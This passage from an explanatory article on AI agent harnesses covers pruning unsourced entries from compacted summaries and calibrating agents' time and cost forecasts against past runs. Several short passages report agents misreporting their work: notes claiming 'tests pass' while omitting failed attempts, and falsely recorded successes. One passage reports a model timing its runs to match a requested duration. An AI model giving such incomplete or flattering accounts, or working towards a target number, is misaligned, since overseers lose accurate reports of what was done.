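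Keeping the log doesn't guarantee that an agent will read it. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, agents searched their full history more often when the compacted text explained what was missing, so a short notice next to the link is worth including. Some information may not be in the log, such as a conclusion the model reached in encrypted reasoning.

### Deleting entries that have no source

Once the log is available, software can check a summary against it. In October 2026, *Prune the Summary, Not the History* introduced Source-Judged Compaction, which runs this check every time the harness compacts the history.

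The researchers examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 called for decisions or next steps, so the summarizing model has to write plans as well as facts. They also used a judge model to check 26,881 entries in summaries written by OpenClaw's compactor. About 18% had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The share was 3% for exact identifiers such as file names, 21% for decisions and 68% for open to-do items. These figures are upper limits, because the judge model tended to be too strict.

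To find out whether such entries did harm, the researchers traced failed runs on AppWorld back to the action that caused each failure. They analysed 35 runs, after leaving out nine on a task whose official solution was faulty. In 29 of the 35, the agent had acted on a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted a tool output, and four were supported.

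In one case, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

The 29 failures aren't independent, since nine of the 35 runs came from variants of one task. If each combination of task type and error is counted once, an entry led to the failure in 15 of 19 cases. Runs that followed a bad entry didn't always fail. On one task, three runs had the same unsupported entry, and one succeeded.

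Source-Judged Compaction works as follows:

1. The harness's usual compactor writes a summary made up of short entries.
2. For each entry, software searches the tool outputs for the most relevant passages and puts them all into one collection.
3. A judge model called Jev reads the entries, the collected passages, the previous summary and the latest step. It gives the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary, rather than only a plan or an interpretation.
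4. Software deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest word for word. The agent continues from this shorter summary, which becomes the "previous summary" at the next compaction.

The check has to run every time, because the compactor keeps writing new unsupported entries, about four decisions or to-do items per summary.

The researchers ran each task three times, and measured the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three:

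| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Summary after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Deletion improved reliability by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The average success rate changed less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and falling by one point in the fourth. The judge cost less than $2 per thousand tasks, and the agent and compactor used slightly fewer tokens overall because the summaries were shorter. But when the summarizing model judged its own entries, reliability fell below that of the ordinary summary in three of the four settings.

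The method checks whether an entry has a source, not whether it is true. In a sample of decisions and to-do items, 92% of the supported entries were correct, but so were 91% of the unsupported ones. The judge recognized only 64% of the supported entries in that sample, so the method would have deleted the other 36%. On one task, the method deleted a useful restriction on who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna worked the restriction out again from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

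Nobody has tested the method on durations. It would probably delete "quick fix, about 15 minutes" if the only basis was the model's own remark, which doesn't count as a source. But if the judge missed the false duration once, it would be in the previous summary, which does count as a source. The harness's measurements should stay where the judge can't delete them.

Deletion could even make a record of failures and detours more misleading. In the import bug example, the agent wondered whether the project still needed the older library. No tool output contains that doubt, so the judge might remove it, making the job look smoother than it was.

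Deletion also can't add what a note omits. The tool outputs support "fixed the import bug, tests pass", so the method would leave that note unchanged, and the three failed attempts would still be missing. To fill such gaps, a model or a person has to start from the log, list the failed attempts and other detours, and add whatever the note lacks. Reading the 85,000 tokens of distinct text once would take a model about 5% of the input tokens that the original run used. The model might make mistakes, so every addition should link to the logged events it describes.

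### Starting from what similar jobs took

With better records, a forecaster can start from how similar past jobs turned out, which is called taking the outside view. Planners of large construction projects have turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides it into five steps. The planner chooses a class of comparable projects, lays out how they turned out, and judges where the new project would fall among them. The planner then assesses how reliable such judgments have been and moves the estimate towards the class average, moving it further if they have been less reliable.

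Suppose an agent's comparable past repairs took a median of 40 minutes, but it forecasts 10 minutes for the next one. If its past forecasts were unrelated to the actual times, the best estimate is still 40 minutes, and if they were perfect, the best estimate is 10. If their accuracy was somewhere in between, the estimate could be 20 minutes, which is halfway between 10 and 40 on a logarithmic scale.

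The procedure also widens the forecast's range to match the spread of past outcomes, as *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains. An agent's harness can do this with very little mathematics. If the next job is drawn from the same mix as *n* earlier jobs, the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest of them is:

> (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Nine past jobs give an 80% range, and 19 give a 90% range, but only if all of them finished. If the harness stopped some at a time limit, the forecast should also give the chance that the new job won't finish within that limit.

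Planners of construction projects usually apply the method to the error in past forecasts. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), which describes the first practical use of the method, draws on cost overruns in 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. It shows how much a planner should add to an estimate for each level of risk they will accept, with larger additions for lower risks. *Survival of the Unfittest* gives a rail example in which investors accept a 50% chance of an overrun, so the planner should add 40%, raising an estimate of $100 million to $140 million.

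There is less evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used it and quotes Kahneman's high praise for it, but neither measures accuracy. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) used 25 completed road projects to calculate how much to add to estimates, which shows how far past estimates were off but not whether later ones improved.

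The method also depends on honestly reported data. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, the hardest and most time-consuming part is getting good projects with valid data. Promoters may deliberately understate a project's cost to get it approved. A 40% addition corrects for the understatement that was typical in the past, but it will be too small if promoters expect it and lower their first estimates further.

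An agent's records can be wrong without any such motive. If many recorded successes are false, the whole class of tasks looks quicker than it is, and averaging more runs won't correct the error. Here too, the recorded outcomes should come from an independent check.

### How well past runs predict new ones

Two studies have tested forecasts of an agent's tokens or cost based on past runs. Neither tested minutes.

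*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* used five coding tasks and one model, Kimi K3. When a formula predicted the cost of one task from the other four, its median error was 161%. One 11-cent run of the new task reduced the error to 36%, and ten such runs reduced it to 25%. After one run, a budget of 1.9 times the prediction was large enough in 90% of cases.

Four tasks are a very small reference class, so the 161% may be weak evidence about an agent with hundreds of past runs. The study is more useful for showing what makes two runs comparable. The average cost of a run rose from 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting to 56 cents at the highest. Reducing a full task description to a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. A past run at another setting, or with a much clearer description, may therefore be a poor basis for a forecast even if the bug was similar.

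Ouyang and colleagues had far more data for TokenCast, their statistical predictor of token use. Before a run started, a version fitted directly to total token use had only 18% less error than always forecasting the median of past runs. The median is therefore a reasonable first forecast and hard to improve on by much.

TokenCast's ranges were more useful. It widened them according to how far outside earlier ranges the past results on a separate set of tasks had fallen. On tasks that GPT-5.4 ran repeatedly, the 90% ranges TokenCast gave before the start contained the actual total 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the model's own ranges, but they were also about twice as wide. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' own ranges tend to be too narrow, so a developer could try widening them in the same way.

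During a run, TokenCast's ranges for the remaining tokens were half as wide as its starting ranges for the total, and they contained the actual value 91% of the time. The forecast could also react to events. In one code repair, it rose when a check failed and fell after the agent found a workaround. All the updates in a run took about 33 milliseconds, so there is little reason to forecast only once.

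But the predictor needed examples of the right kind of work. On a type of task it hadn't seen, its forecasts of the remaining tokens had 47% more error than the agent's own. After it had adapted to 20 tasks of that type, its forecasts had 15% less error than the agent's. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) similarly warns that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technology. Until an agent has done a couple of dozen jobs of a new kind, its own forecast may be the better starting point.

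### Fitting past results to past forecasts

An agent's own forecast may contain information that records of similar past jobs lack, such as how complicated the new request sounds. A developer can keep that information and correct the forecast's bias through recalibration, which means comparing earlier forecasts with what happened and adjusting new ones accordingly.

The simplest correction divides every forecast by a single factor. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts in AgentTime were about three times too high, so dividing by three lowers its median forecast from 15 minutes to 5, close to the median runtime of 6. Individual forecasts would still be unreliable. If the errors are roughly log-normal, an 80% range around a corrected forecast of 5 minutes would run from about 1 minute to 23, so a developer who reports only "5 minutes" leaves out how much the errors in past runs varied.

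A single factor also assumes that the agent exaggerates short and long jobs equally. With enough past runs, a developer can fit a line instead:

> log(actual) = a + b · log(forecast)

If *b* is 1, the line multiplies every forecast by the same factor. If *b* is 0, the agent's forecasts contain no information about which jobs are longer, and the line gives every job the same typical time. Values in between move the forecast part of the way towards that typical time, as a planner does in reference class forecasting.

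For example, suppose the line turns a 15-minute forecast into 5 minutes and *b* is 0.7. It then turns a 60-minute forecast into about 13 minutes, while dividing by three would give 20. The line makes a larger correction because very long forecasts are often that long partly by chance.

The slope of 0.89 that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported for Sol describes how its forecasts change with the actual runtime. To correct a forecast, a developer needs to know how the runtime changes with the forecast. Inverting their equation would give the wrong correction because the forecasts are noisy.

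Recalibration takes little work once the harness stores each forecast next to the actual result, but it needs a fair number of runs. With errors as scattered as Sol's, a correction factor estimated from 20 runs has a standard error of about 30%, and one estimated from 200 runs has a standard error of about 9%. The developer should also test the correction on runs that weren't used to fit it.

The working agent shouldn't see the corrected forecast, because it might treat the number as a target. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time.

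### Why the correction needs refitting

Sol's factor of three would be wrong for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It would change their median forecasts to 5 minutes too, but Fable 5.1's median runtime was 13 minutes and GPT-6 Astra's was 10.

The harness can also affect how long a model takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in both Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks with the same requested durations, and its runs took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. For Astra, the difference was only 7%, so a developer can't apply one harness adjustment to every model. The runs with swapped harnesses also went through a different provider, which may have contributed to the differences.

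Each unit of measurement also needs its own correction factor. The models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their token use, so dividing their token forecasts by three would push forecasts that are already too low even lower.

A factor can become outdated without anyone noticing, for example when a provider updates its model. *ACEM* (2026) proposes a cost model for software development with agents and predicts that the model's fixed constants will become less accurate as models and tools change. It suggests recalibrating automatically when the rate at which people reject the agents' work changes, but leaves testing this to future research. For time forecasts, the forecast ratio is a more direct signal. If the corrected forecasts for the last 20 jobs are mostly too low, the developer should refit the factor. Any change to what the agent's records contain is another reason to refit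 it.

### A forecasting program that learned to read past outcomes

A program can also learn to forecast from an archive of past results. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, studied agents that improve by repeatedly changing their own code. Before each new version was tested on the benchmark, a separate program used a language model to forecast how the version would do on every task. The forecasting program started with simple instructions, and every five rounds an agent could rewrite the program's code and instructions based on earlier forecasts and results.

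In one coding run, the rewritten program read the archived results, calculated how often each task had ended in each outcome, and added those rates to the information for the next forecast. Under its new instructions, the rates were a starting point that specific evidence about the latest change could override. A later forecast cited the rates.

Xie and colleagues compared the old and new programs on one past change to the agent, for a small Python exercise called Beer Song. The old program had given a 57% chance of success, and the new one gave 32%. The agent's solution had in fact failed its tests.

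A fairer test used results collected after the agent had proposed the rewrite. The score was the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each of the four possible outcomes a 25% chance scores 0.75. The new program reduced the loss by about 3.5%, from 0.617 to 0.595. The rewrite may have changed more than the use of past rates, so the rates may not account for all of this small gain.

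Across five coding runs, only 19 of 28 proposed rewrites of the program had a lower Brier loss than the version in use. The system adopted a new version only if it forecast individual tasks better on later results and was no worse at forecasting the overall score after its average bias was removed. The system also subtracted the current program's average past error from its forecasts of the overall score, and re-estimated that error for each new version. A developer could test each new time correction the same way, by running it alongside the old one and switching only if it does better on new jobs.

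The archive held results from the benchmark's own tests, so false reports of success couldn't distort the rates. But the program predicted success rather than how long tasks would take. A harness that stored durations could give a forecaster typical times in the same way, but Xie and colleagues didn't test that.
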